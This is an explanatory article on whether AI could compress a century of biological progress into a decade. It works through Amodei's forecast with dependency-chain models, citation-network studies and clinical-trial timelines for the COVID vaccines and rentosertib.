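# Compressing a century of science into a few years with AI: how plausible it is, and whether the change would be gradual

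## What exactly is being claimed?

Some people who build or study artificial intelligence expect it to speed up research so much that a century's worth of discoveries would arrive within a few years. The best-known forecast comes from Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) predicts that AI would let biology and medicine make as much progress in 5 to 10 years as human biologists would otherwise make in 50 to 100. Amodei calls this the "compressed 21st century". If it happened, people now in middle age could expect to see most diseases defeated, and Amodei thinks the human lifespan might also double.

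The forecast is conditional on a kind of AI that did not exist when he wrote it, so its meaning depends mostly on what that AI is.

### The AI he has in mind, and when the clock starts

Amodei dislikes the term "artificial general intelligence" and writes instead of "powerful AI", which he summarizes as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, including biology, programming and engineering. It can do anything a person working remotely can do through a computer, such as ordering materials or giving instructions to a laboratory. It can complete tasks that last hours, days or weeks on its own, asking for clarification when it needs to. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment. The computers used to train it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, separately or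 together.

The speed range is based on 2024 AI models, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20 seconds.

The 5 to 10 years begin when such a system exists. In October 2024 Amodei thought this could happen as early as 2026, though he allowed that it could take much longer. If it happened in 2026, the compressed century would be complete between 2031 and 2036. Nobody can hold him to those dates, however, because the definition combines several abilities that may not arrive together. An AI could prove theorems that no mathematician had been able to prove and still be poor at running a three-week laboratory project. Two people who agreed about everything a system could do might still disagree about whether the 5 to 10 years had begun.

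Amodei also imagines AI doing biology as a "virtual biologist" that chooses the experiments, directs lab robots or human technicians to carry them out, and invents new ways to measure things. Many biologists object that better analysis cannot make up for bad data, but they are thinking of AI as a way to analyse data.

### Three figures

The essay gives three figures for how fast this AI might advance biology. Dividing the years of progress by the calendar years yields an average speed as a multiple of "normal", the pace of human researchers without AI.

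| Progress | Calendar time | Average speed | Amodei's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 100 years | 5 to 10 years | about 10 times normal | his main prediction |
| 1,000 years | 5 to 10 years | 100 to 200 times normal | "open" to it |
| 100 years | 1 year | 100 times normal | "very skeptical" |

Amodei is willing to consider that AI could compress a thousand years of science into ten, but he doubts it could compress a hundred years into one, even though the average speed is the same. He argues that the first results have to take some minimum time, however clever the researchers are.

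The tenfold figure rests on Amodei's estimate that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. An example is CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system that biologists turned into a general tool for editing genes. He thinks a much larger supply of talented researchers could raise the rate of such discoveries tenfold or more, and that progress in the rest of biology and medicine would mostly follow.

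Amodei's evidence for this is historical. The same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to see what they could do with it. Successful projects were often scrappy or began as afterthoughts, so a shortage of money does not seem to explain the delays. This evidence makes tenfold a reasonable guess from someone who knows the field, but Amodei himself calls it a guess, and no model or dataset supports it.

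The prediction covers biology and medicine, though people often repeat it as though it covered all of science. Amodei applies the same reasoning to neuroscience, which he treats as a branch of biology that also advances through new tools. The essay discusses poverty, government and work later on, but deliberately leaves out robotics, manufacturing and energy. AI could speed up progress in biology and medicine more or less than in other fields. Biologists have to wait for cells to grow, a delay that mathematicians don't face, but Amodei thinks medicine has an unusually good record of putting inventions to use once they work.

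### Neither instant nor negligible

Amodei places his forecast between two positions that he finds equally implausible. One is that a superior intelligence would improve itself, solve every scientific and engineering problem almost at once, and transform the world in seconds or days. He answers that even a country of geniuses would have to build hardware and wait for experiments. The other is that real-world data or social factors already limit the pace of progress, so extra intelligence would add very little. He credits the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matt Yglesias with raising this as a serious concern, but says he can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very smart people would make much faster progress.

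To find the truth between these positions, Amodei borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it runs out of planes, hiring more pilots does not help. He proposes asking the same about intelligence, which means asking how much a given task gains from more of it (the "marginal returns to intelligence") and what runs short when it is plentiful. He names five things that could run short or stand in the way.

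The most obvious limit is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and an AI that thinks a hundred times faster than a person still has to wait for bacteria to grow.

Another limit is the need for data. Amodei writes that "in its absence more intelligence does not help" where nobody has made the relevant measurements (quoted in IP Carrier's *What Would Artificial General Intelligence be Capable of Doing?*, 2024). The biology writer Niko McCarty, in *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei's essay, thinks Amodei understates this problem. McCarty doubts that even a superintelligent system could be used to its full potential in biology today, because there are too few high-quality datasets to train it on.

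Intrinsic complexity also makes some systems hard to predict. In chaotic systems, small errors in measuring the present state grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, starting with measurements a thousand times more accurate adds only about ten days of useful prediction, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. Living things are also hard to predict because their parts overlap in function. McCarty gives the example of mice lacking Akt1, a gene for an important signalling protein, which scientists had deleted. About 40 percent died as newborns, but the rest survived and appeared entirely normal.

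Constraints from humans include laws, clinical trials, and people's reluctance to change their habits. Amodei adds that an AI with good values would not want to break laws or harm people to go faster, so it would accept these constraints partly by choice.

Finally there are physical laws. No amount of ingenuity will send a signal faster than light.

Amodei treats only the physical laws as absolute. He expects the other limits to hold intelligence back heavily at first and less over time, because intelligence can work on the limits themselves. For example, an AI might devise a test on cells in a dish that replaces a slow animal experiment, or help reform how regulators run clinical trials. The framework is a useful guide to where delays will arise, but the figure of ten comes from his separate judgment about the rate of major discoveries.

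### What counts as a year of progress

All these figures use the same unit, the amount that human researchers would have achieved in one calendar year without AI. Once most laboratories use AI, people can only estimate that amount. Even for past years, the amount depends on what one counts.

Scientific papers are easy to count, but their number can rise without adding to what people know. An AI that writes a page in 20 seconds could multiply the world's output of papers long before it cured a disease.

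Amodei prefers to measure progress by major discoveries, which are closer to what people care about. At one a year, a century of biology is roughly a hundred discoveries. He suggests imagining what "10 CRISPR's and 50 CAR-T's" would bring (CAR-T is a cancer treatment that re-engineers a patient's own immune cells). But people often recognise a major discovery only in hindsight. For example, it is unclear whether the progress due to CRISPR belongs to the 1980s, when biologists came across it, or to the years when they learned to edit genes with it.

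The performance of tools can also be a misleading measure of scientific progress. According to McCarty, the cost of reading a human genome fell from $100 million in 2001 to $700 in 2021, a factor of more than 100,000. Over a similar period, the cost of making DNA fell about 200-fold, and it has not fallen since 2020. Understanding of what genes do has advanced far less than the ability to read them, so measuring genetics by the price of sequencing would wrongly suggest that the field had already made several centuries of progress in two decades.

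Lives saved may be the measure that matters most, but it is the last to improve, because a drug has to pass its trials and reach patients before it saves anyone. The wait is even longer for treatments against ageing. Amodei notes that scientists could double the human lifespan within his 5 to 10 years and not yet know it.

Economic output is a convenient measure because statisticians already record it. Amodei has suggested that powerful AI might bring growth of 10 to 20 percent a year. Over ten years, 10 percent growth multiplies an economy by about 2.6, and 20 percent growth multiplies it by about 6.2. An economy that normally grows at 2 percent a year would need 48 years for the smaller increase and 92 years for the larger one, which is close to "50 to 100 years in 10". But the match depends on the normal growth rate assumed. At 3 percent, the same decade would equal only 32 to 62 years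 of normal growth.

These measures can differ by a factor of ten or more, as large as the speed-up Amodei predicts. A claim about "a century of progress" therefore can't be tested until someone specifies how progress is measured, and few of the people who make such claims do.

### What Amodei and others have said since

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei repeated his definition of powerful AI and wrote that the world would likely get a "century of scientific and economic progress compressed into a decade". This is broader than his 2024 prediction because it includes the economy and the rest of science. The essay is about the dangers of AI, and in it he assumes the broader claim without arguing for it, then discusses what might go wrong when so much changes so quickly.

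In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei put the chance of a "country of geniuses" within ten years at 90 percent. His hunch was that it would come in 2026 or 2027. He called its arrival the "starting gun" and asked how long it would then take to cure every disease. Someone would have to discover each cure, manufacture it, get it through regulators and deliver it to patients. He said that COVID vaccines took a year and a half to reach everyone, and that polio survives in remote places some 50 years after a vaccine became available. He expects AI's benefits to spread faster than anything before them, but still with limits, in a "middle world where things are extremely fast, but not instant".

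AI companies can train their systems most reliably on tasks with checkable answers, such as writing code. In the same interview, Amodei said he was almost certain that AI will also master tasks without checkable answers, but his remaining uncertainty is about those tasks. One of his examples of such a task is "some fundamental scientific discovery like CRISPR", and his tenfold figure depends on discoveries of that kind.

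William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research organisation Forethought, reached a similar number by a different method. They calculated how much research effort AI could add, and on that basis expect a century of technological progress in under a decade. Their forecast covers technology in general, while Amodei's original one covers biology.

A more extreme figure has been attributed to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. After he appeared on the podcast of the investment firm a16z on 6 December 2026, EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Says AI Could Compress Scientific Progress* (2026) reported that he said one year of AI-assisted research could rival 100 to 1,000 years of progress. Amodei is very skeptical of the speed at the lower end of that range, and the upper end is ten times faster.

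Altman's published words are more tentative. In 凤凰网's edited Chinese transcript, *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026), a host, not Altman, raises the idea of squeezing a thousand years of invention into one. Altman replied that it is hard to have a strong intuition about how quickly models much smarter than people could do things. Tom Sanders's Newsweek report, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (2026), quotes the rest of the sentence as "is that a thousand years or a hundred years or something else". Altman was uncertain across a very wide range and did not commit to any figure within it.

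He also told the hosts that GDP may fall even as people's quality of life rises a lot, because AI will make so many things cheap. If he is right, GDP could be a misleading measure of progress. He expects big advances in biology and medicine in 2027. But he said he had no strong sense of how much progress slows when AI needs data from the physical world, and that experts in those fields had given him widely differing predictions.

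## How could a thousand years in ten be easier than a hundred in one?

Amodei's two judgments look contradictory. If biologists made 1,000 years of progress in 10 calendar years, they would average 100 years of progress per calendar year, so at least one calendar year would have to contain 100 or more. If they took only 5 years, at least one would have to contain 200 or more. Anyone who thinks the thousand-year figure is possible must therefore accept that a century of progress can happen in a single year.

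The two judgments are consistent only if "100 years in 1 year" means the first year after powerful AI arrives. Amodei's reasons for doubt fit that reading. He writes that a century in one year would require many things to go right the first time, including animal experiments and the design of microscopes and expensive laboratories. He expects an "unavoidable constant delay" because experiments and hardware take time, and researchers have to repeat them some minimum number of times to learn what they cannot deduce. But he thinks "massive parallelism" may be possible on top of that delay, with a very large number of projects running side by side.

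### A delay that researchers pay once

Amodei gives no equation, but the simplest version of his argument is

T = D + P/R

where T is the calendar time needed, D is the delay before the first results, P is the amount of progress in years, and R is the throughput, the years of progress that arrive per calendar year once results start to come. A whisky distillery works in the same way. It cannot sell ten-year-old whisky in its third year, however many casks it fills. Once the first casks are ready, though, it can sell as much each year as it laid down ten years earlier.

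Suppose the delay is 4 years and the throughput is 200 years of progress per year. No progress arrives in the first four years, and after that a century's worth arrives every six months. The first 100 years of progress then take 4 + 100/200 = 4.5 years, and 1,000 years take 4 + 1,000/200 = 9 years, which is only twice as long for ten times the progress.

Amodei can consistently hold both views with any delay above zero, though a very short one would make his strong scepticism about the first year look odd. If 1,000 years of progress take exactly ten calendar years, including a delay of D years, the steady rate after the delay must be 1,000/(10 − D) years of progress per calendar year, and the first century takes 1 + 0.9D years. With no delay, the first century takes one year and the two claims are equivalent. With a delay of six months it takes almost a year and a half, and with a delay of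 four years it takes 4.6 years.

His remarks about medicine suggest the delay would be a few years, though he doesn't give a number. He thinks a drug that works really well could get from start to finish in about a year, and that researchers would need "a few tries". Three or four tries of a year each would mean a delay of three or four years.

The harder number to justify is the throughput. With a delay of four years, Amodei's main prediction of a century in ten years needs a throughput of only about 17. The thousand-year version needs 167, ten times as much. A high throughput also means an enormous amount of unfinished work. If each project takes 4 years and 200 years' worth of progress comes out every year, then laboratories must have 800 years' worth under way at any time. At Amodei's rate of about one major discovery a year, that is 800 projects that will each end in something like CRISPR,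 plus all those that will fail. (Whether there would be enough laboratories for this is a separate problem.)

They would also need enough good problems to work on. Amodei believes that scientists who were smarter and better at connecting existing knowledge could already make "hundreds" of major discoveries. That would be enough for a century of progress, and perhaps several. A thousand years of progress would take about a thousand discoveries, so unless "hundreds" is a large underestimate, many of them would have to build on others that nobody has made yet. The equation leaves this out because it includes only one wait for researchers.

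### A delay at every link

A better model treats discoveries as a network. Each discovery is a point, and an arrow runs to it from every earlier discovery that it needs. Two discoveries with no path of arrows between them can proceed at the same time. Two discoveries on the same path cannot. However many researchers there are, the whole network takes at least

T ≥ L × t

where L is the number of links in the longest chain and t is the shortest time in which anyone can complete a link. (If the links take different times, the limit is the chain with the largest total.)

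Suppose a century of biology contains a chain of 20 rounds of experiments, each of which depends on the result of the one before. If a round takes three months, the chain takes five years. To fit it into one year, researchers would have to finish each round in about 18 days, including the time to interpret the results and set up the next round. Some work with bacteria could be done that quickly, but most work with mice could not.

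Project managers have used this idea since the late 1950s. *Understanding Main Path Analysis* (2025), a guide to finding the important routes through citation networks, traces the use of longest paths back to a 1959 paper by Kelley and Walker, who developed the critical path method for scheduling projects. A house needs foundations before walls and walls before a roof, so those three jobs set the earliest date the house can be finished. A delay to the walls will push that date back, but hiring a second gardener will not bring it forward.

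In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Fred Brooks wrote that adding people to a late software project makes it later, a related idea that software engineers call Brooks's law. One of his reasons was that some tasks have to happen in order. He compared them to pregnancy, which takes nine months no matter how many women are assigned to it. His other reasons were that newcomers need training and that larger teams spend more time coordinating. Ten people form 45 pairs who may need to talk, and a hundred people form 4,950. Copies of an AI might need less training and might share information more easily, so those delays could shrink, but some tasks would still have to happen in order.

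AI could still change both L and t. Amodei notes that it might choose better experiments and learn more from the first round, so that the second could go straight to the important questions, which would remove links from the chain. Researchers can also save some time by running more experiments at once. If a team runs three rounds of three months each, and each round tests ten variations on the best result so far, the work takes 30 experiments and nine months. Testing every combination at once takes only three months, but it requires 1,000 experiments. The number of experiments grows tenfold with every round the team skips, and the method works only if someone can list the options in advance, which nobody can do for experiments that depend on a microscope not yet invented.

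### What has to be true of the chains

The thousand-year claim depends on how much the longest chain grows as progress accumulates. If the chain grows in proportion to total progress, then 1,000 years of progress contain a chain ten times as long as the one in 100 years, and take at least ten times as long. In that case, "1,000 in 10" is exactly as hard as "100 in 1", and anyone very skeptical of one should be very skeptical of the other.

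For Amodei to be right, the chain must grow more slowly than that. The table shows four possibilities, assuming that the next century of progress needs 20 rounds in a row and that science starts with a stock of one century's worth of discoveries. The stock matters because new discoveries build on old ones. Adding 100 years of progress would double it, and adding 1,000 instead would multiply it by 11.

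| How the longest chain grows | Rounds for 100 years | Rounds for 1,000 years | Time for 1,000 years at 3 months a round | Longest round that fits 1,000 years into 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all: the extra discoveries are all side by side | 20 | 20 | 5 years | 183 days |
| With the logarithm of the total stock | 20 | 69 | 17 years | 53 days |
| With the square root of the total stock | 20 | 112 | 28 years | 33 days |
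| In proportion to the total stock | 20 | 200 | 50 years | 18 days |

A century in one year needs rounds of 18 days in every row. Amodei is right on both counts if the shortest possible round is longer than 18 days but no longer than the figure in the last column. No round length meets both conditions in the bottom row.

The middle rows support him less than one might expect. Although a logarithm grows very slowly in the long run, the thousand-year chain is still about three and a half times as long as the hundred-year one, and at three months a round it takes 17 years. A larger starting stock of knowledge brings the result closer to the proportional case, because each new century adds a smaller share to what people already know. But the figure of 20 rounds for a century is only an illustration. If a century needed 10 rounds, the logarithmic case would need about 35 for a millennium, which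 would fit into nine years at three months each.

Amodei expects short chains because, although some major discoveries depend on earlier ones, "many, perhaps most, are independent". His examples partly support this. Scientists could have developed optogenetics, which makes neurons fire in response to light, without waiting for mRNA vaccines, and mRNA vaccines without waiting for CAR-T. But other parts of his essay suggest longer chains. He says that CRISPR has needed constant improvement to make it accurate enough for safe use in people, and his list of possible future discoveries includes a more selective CRISPR and more advanced cell therapies, both of which extend existing chains. He also quotes the biologist Sydney Brenner's view that progress depends on new techniques, new discoveries and new ideas, "probably in that order". If Brenner is right, many discoveries will have to wait for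 new tools.

### How deep the chains are in practice

Citations are the easiest place to look for chains, since papers and patents list the earlier work they refer to. Citation networks are mostly wide and shallow. *Information Diffusion in Computer Science Citation Networks* (2009) measured how often following references led from one paper to another in two large collections of computer science papers. This was possible for only 0.65 percent of pairs in the Association for Computing Machinery's collection and 0.41 percent in that of CiteSeer, a search engine for papers. The true shares are probably higher, because references to work outside the collections are missing, but most pairs of papers could apparently have appeared in either order.

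Batagelj, in *Efficient Algorithms for Citation Network Analysis*, likewise describes real citation networks as relatively shallow. He applied the critical path method to a network of 3.77 million US patents from 1963 to 1999, and the path it found ran through the development of liquid-crystal displays. *Understanding Main Path Analysis* says that the longest path in a citation network does not usually pass through a large fraction of the network.

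These are snapshots, but the thousand-year claim depends on how depth changes with size. In *The Longest Path in the Price Model*, Evans, Calmon and Vasiliauskaite (2019) studied this using a simple model of how scientific literature grows. Each new paper cites a fixed number of earlier ones, some chosen at random and others with probability proportional to the citations they already have. They simulated networks of up to 100 million papers and found that the longest chain grows with the logarithm of the number of papers, as in the second row of the table.

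They also derived a formula for a shorter chain, found by always stepping back to the most recent paper cited. The longest chain must have at least as many links as this one, which has roughly m(1 − p) ln N links, where m is the number of citations per paper, p is the share that go to already popular papers, and N is the number of papers. With five citations per paper and p = 0.375, the shorter chain has about 58 links in a network of 100 million papers, and ten times as many papers would add about seven. The longest chain gains more links with each tenfold increase, but it also grows logarithmically.

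This would be good news for Amodei if real science worked like the model, but Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the model is not very realistic. In particular, it leaves out researchers' preference for citing recent work, which could make a large difference. If every paper cited something from the year before, a thousand years of papers would contain a chain of a thousand links, however many papers came out each year.

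Another model gives an intermediate answer. *A Geometric Principle for Path Selection in Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) treats a citation network as points scattered through a space with d dimensions. The typical step along the longest path may then shrink as N^(−1/d) as the number of points N grows. If the points fill the same region more densely, the number of steps grows as the d-th root of N, or the square root in two dimensions. The paper argues that the longest path may be the right one for following an innovation, because it may develop through many small advances that each contribute to the final result.

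The most relevant evidence for medicine comes from vaccines. In *Order in Innovation*, Ho, Price and colleagues (2023) traced references back from the regulatory approvals of eight vaccines, including four against COVID-19, through clinical trials, patents and papers. They then looked for the longest path, which they expected to contain the steps that had held up the rest. For Moderna's COVID vaccine, this path ran from early attempts at an mRNA vaccine against influenza, through ways of delivering mRNA in fatty particles and modifying it so that the body would make more of the protein, to the trials and the emergency authorisation. They suggest that work far from the path could perhaps have been done in parallel. For the BioNTech vaccine, most of the work they checked far from the path was clinical research on how common various diseases are and who is at risk.

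Ho and colleagues also measured the time between steps. In the network for Imvanex, a smallpox vaccine, the early papers on the longest path came between 50 and 1,300 days apart, and the later ones about a year apart. Overall, the number of steps rose roughly in line with calendar time. If all of medicine advanced like that, a century would contain a chain of about 100 steps and a millennium about 1,000. In this proportional case the argument would fail, because a thousand years in ten and a hundred in one would both require about 100 steps a year.

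There are good reasons not to read the vaccine study so literally. Many papers on the longest path made only small contributions, and Ho and colleagues say they cannot prove that the critical steps lie on it. They also stopped adding documents three steps back from each approval, which limits what their networks can show about depth. A year between two papers includes time spent on grant applications, peer review and other work, so it is a poor measure of how quickly a determined team could have taken the step.

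Citations are a poor record of which research depends on which. Evans and colleagues mention evidence that authors may not have directly used about 70 percent of the works they cite, which would make chains of dependence look longer than they are. But chains can also look shorter than they are, because researchers also learn from sources they don't cite, and failed experiments often go unpublished even when a team could not have succeeded without them.

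Mathematics offers a cleaner test. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and its compiler records every earlier result that a proof uses, including those the author never wrote out. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed Lean's largest library, which contains 308,129 theorems, definitions and similar items with 8.4 million dependencies between them. The longest chain of dependencies had only 84 links.

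The library's files form a deeper network than its theorems do. A computer compiling all 7,563 files has to process at least 161 of them in sequence, however many processors it has. If every file took equally long, unlimited processors would make the job only about 47 times faster. The extra depth comes from how people have organised the library. A file has to wait for everything in the files it imports, but Li and colleagues found that it typically uses only 1.6 percent of what it imports. Research may contain similar waits that better organisation could remove.

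In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) measured how much mathematics each level of depth makes possible. They expanded each item in the same library by replacing every definition and theorem it relied on with its full contents, until only basic symbols were left. The expanded length roughly doubled with each extra level. Ten times as much content therefore needs only three or four more levels, which again suggests that depth grows logarithmically. However, this method counts a theorem again every time a proof uses it, so twice the length does not mean twice as many discoveries.

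A project with a single difficult goal can be much deeper. *FormaTheoria* (2026) describes an effort to translate into Lean part of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The part leading to one major result, the Bender–Suzuki theorem, has 30,298 theorems and definitions, about a tenth as many as Mathlib. Half of them have a depth of two or less, but the theorem at the top has a depth of 458. One stretch of 19 levels has exactly one item at each level. The comparison with Mathlib's depth of 84 is rough, because authors can divide a proof into larger or smaller pieces. Even so, it suggests that depth depends less on how much people know than on what they are trying to reach. One hard result may need hundreds of steps in a row, even though a much larger collection that grows in all directions can stay shallow.

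If biology is similar, Amodei's argument is more convincing for a thousand years of progress spread over many diseases and tools than for any single problem that turns out to require many discoveries in sequence. The argument depends on how the longest chain of major biological discoveries has grown over time, which none of these studies measured. The evidence makes it plausible that most discoveries do not depend on one another, but it does not establish that the longest chain would stay short enough. The table shows that even slow growth can be too much if rounds take three months.

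### A thousand years of breadth

If AI made a thousand years' worth of discoveries in ten years by working on everything at once, those discoveries would all lie within a limited number of steps of what people know today, so the result would not be the science of the year 3000.

Suppose a large group of brilliant scholars in the year 1000 could pursue every promising idea of their time but could not build on the results. They might have invented hundreds of better ploughs, ships and herbal remedies, but however many they produced, they would not have arrived at antibiotics. Antibiotics came after the germ theory of disease, which owed a great deal to microscopes, which in turn needed good lenses.

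The comparison is too harsh in one respect, because ten years would leave time for some experiments that build on earlier results. At three months a round, researchers could complete 40 rounds in a row. The scholars could also have gone a long way in 40 rounds, since most of the centuries between lenses and antibiotics were not spent waiting for experiments to finish. But 40 rounds in a thousand years is one every 25 years. If small steps count, human science would almost certainly have taken dependent steps more often than that, in which case some of what people would have known in the year 3000 would still be out of reach.

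This would hardly matter to many patients. Someone with cancer needs a treatment that works, whether it came from a long chain of discoveries or a short one. Amodei pictures the compressed century as a batch of new CRISPRs and CAR-Ts, which mostly means breadth. But a cure that depends on three or four tools that do not yet exist cannot come until all of them have been invented.

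## How long do experiments and clinical trials take, and how far can AI shorten them?

Amodei's argument works only if the first results take a few years at most, but a new drug takes much longer today. According to *Some Aspects and Convergence of Human and Veterinary Drug Repositioning*, bringing a drug to market takes 10 to 15 years, a figure that has barely changed in two decades. At that pace, a drug that AI started looking for on its first day would reach patients at the end of Amodei's ten years at the earliest, and as much as five years later.

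### From a target to a pharmacy

Most projects begin with a target, usually a protein that seems to drive a disease. Researchers look for a molecule that acts on the target, then test that molecule on cells. McCarty writes that cloning a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells, which nearly every experiment in molecular biology requires, takes up to a week. Human cells divide only about once a day, so growing a thousand of them into a million takes ten doublings, or about ten days, no matter how intelligent the person or machine running the experiment is.

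Experiments on animals take longer. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, the geneticist Ran Blekhman describes mouse colonies that take many months to breed, and disease models in which the mice have to grow old before researchers can measure anything.

Trials in people then come in three phases. The times in the table are averages from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* for drugs that succeeded between 2011 and 2020. The pass rates come from Chancellor's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024) and cover nearly 11,000 drug programmes between 2014 and 2023. The trial sizes come from *Artificial Clinic Intelligence (ACI)*.

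| Stage | What it tests | People | Typical time | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Safety and dose | 20 to 100 | 2.3 years | 47% |
| Phase 2 | First evidence that the drug works | 100 to 300 | 3.6 years | 28% |
| Phase 3 | Benefit compared with a placebo or another treatment | Several hundred to several thousand | 3.3 years | 55% |
| Approval | Regulators review the evidence | None | 1.3 years | 92% |

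The times add up to 10.5 years. Multiplying the pass rates gives a 6.7 percent chance of approval, so companies have to start about 15 drugs in human trials for each one that regulators approve.

Failures are expensive, but they do not always add to the wait, because companies can test many drugs at once. If each drug for a disease had an independent 6.7 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 65 percent with 15 drugs and 96 percent with 45. But drugs for the same disease often depend on the same theory of what causes it. If that theory is wrong, they all fail, and researchers have to start again with what they have learned. Alzheimer's disease is a likely example. Amodei says that it is somehow related to the protein beta-amyloid, but that the details seem very complex.

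### How much of the wait is biology?

Testing what a drug does after a year of treatment takes at least a year. The rest of a trial's time goes to finding patients, preparing hospitals, deciding whether to continue and waiting for permission.

Across the industry, the average time in clinical development rose from 8.9 years in 2024 to 10 years in 2025, and the time needed to enrol patients rose from 14.9 to 16.3 months, according to figures from the research company IQVIA reported in Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). Gaps between trials added about 17 months in total, according to IQVIA's *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (2025), and grew by another three months the following year, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026).

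On a rough estimate from these figures, most of the ten years does not seem to be time that the human body requires. If each of three trials took 16 months to fill, enrolment would take about four years. The gaps between trials would add 20 months and the regulator's review about 16. That makes roughly seven years, which leaves three for treating patients, following them and analysing the results. The true figure is probably somewhat more than three, because small Phase 1 trials tend to fill faster and doctors treat the first patients while they are still recruiting the last.

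Some of the other delays vary so much from place to place that they seem unnecessary. *CANLead*, an article about early cancer trials, says that Canadian hospitals take an average of 17 weeks to start a trial, compared with approval times of two weeks in Australia and three in South Korea. The comparison is not exact, because a hospital has more to do after approval before it can treat anyone. Recruitment is a problem almost everywhere. It delays about 80 percent of trials, often by one to six months, according to *Improving Participant Recruitment in Clinical Trials*, and many hospitals that join a trial enrol few patients or none.

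### The COVID vaccines

The COVID vaccines are the best evidence of how fast drug development can go. Vaccines used to take 10 to 15 years to develop, and Quillette's *The End of Pestilence* (2021) puts the time for the COVID vaccines at 11 months. These are the main dates for Moderna's mRNA vaccine.

| Date | Event | Days since the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2020 | Scientists in China publish the genetic sequence of the virus | 0 |
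| 13 January | Moderna and US government scientists settle the design of the vaccine | 2 |
| 16 March | First volunteer receives a dose | 65 |
| 27 July | Phase 3 begins | 198 |
| 16 November | Moderna announces that the vaccine works | 310 |
| 18 December | US regulators authorise it | 342 |

The design took two days out of 342. Even an AI that could have produced it instantly would have brought the vaccine forward by less than one percent of the total. (The design could be so quick because, as the chain of papers behind the vaccine shows, researchers had spent many years on mRNA and on how to deliver it.)

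Vaccine companies saved time mainly by overlapping steps they would normally do in order. They merged Phase 1 with Phase 2, or Phase 2 with Phase 3 (Asterisk, *From Warp Speed to 100 Days*), and manufactured doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. This is normally too risky, because a vaccine may well be more likely than not to fail at each stage, and a single Phase 3 trial can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2020 governments took on much of that risk.

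The trials could also end early if the results were clear. Wiecek notes in *Pandemic clinical trials* that Pfizer's original plan allowed a first look at the data after only 32 people had caught COVID. Pfizer later dropped that step, and its first analysis counted 94 cases.

Amodei thinks even this was too slow, and that regulators should arguably have approved the mRNA vaccines in about two months. He says approval took nine, so he seems to be counting from the first dose in a volunteer, since that dose came more than two months after the sequence.

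Two months from the first dose is extremely tight. Moderna's second dose came four weeks after the first, and full protection took about another two weeks. That would have left about two weeks to learn whether vaccinated people caught COVID less often. US regulators also wanted a typical participant to have had two months of safety monitoring after the last dose. Regulators could have met Amodei's date only by relaxing that rule and accepting faster evidence, such as antibody levels in the blood.

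Challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers, could also have produced evidence faster. AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* reports that 38,000 people in 166 countries offered to take part in one. It estimates that challenge trials starting in July could have finished in two months, while the actual Phase 3 trials took four. That would have saved about two months, far less than the seven Amodei has in mind.

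People also disagreed about whether speed was worth the risk. In *My vaccine crackpottery*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that the vaccines could have come much sooner, but he considered the objection that rushing them would have scared people away. Between 16 and 40 percent of Americans, depending on the poll, already said they would refuse one. *Should we bypass phase 3 trials* (2020), from the medical blog Respectful Insolence, compared proposals to offer vaccines before Phase 3 was complete with "right-to-try" campaigns, which seek access to unproven drugs for dying patients. The case for caution is stronger for vaccines, because doctors give them to healthy people.

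COVID is a poor guide to how quickly trials for other diseases can run, because so many people were catching it that a trial could get an answer within months. Learning whether a drug prevents Alzheimer's would take years, however quickly regulators worked.

### Rentosertib, a drug found with AI

A more ordinary example is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs for no known reason. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI to choose the drug's target, the enzyme TNIK, and to design the molecule that blocks it.

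Insilico's early work was fast. The company began around 2019, chose its drug candidate 18 months later, and got through the first tests in people 30 months after starting, according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*. Phase 2a, a small trial for early signs that a drug works, started in 2023. GEN's *Insilico's AI Candidate for IPF Doses First Patient in Phase II* reports parallel studies in China and the United States. The Chinese study treated each patient for 12 weeks, but more than a year passed between its first patient and its results in late 2024.

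That study had 71 patients. Seventeen took a placebo, and three groups of 18 took 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day. It mainly tested safety, but doctors also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial* (2026) reports that it rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the group on 60 mg once a day. In the placebo group it fell by about 20 mL. People with the disease often lose around 200 mL a year, so a real gain of that size would matter a lot to them. But with so few patients in each group, chance could explain much of the difference, and 12 weeks is too short to show whether the benefit lasts.

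Insilico then decided to skip Phase 2b, the larger trial that usually comes next, and go straight to Phase 3 in China, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. Even so, it treated its first Phase 3 patient on 9 September 2026, almost two years after the Phase 2a results. According to Insilico Medicine (2026), the trial's lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well.

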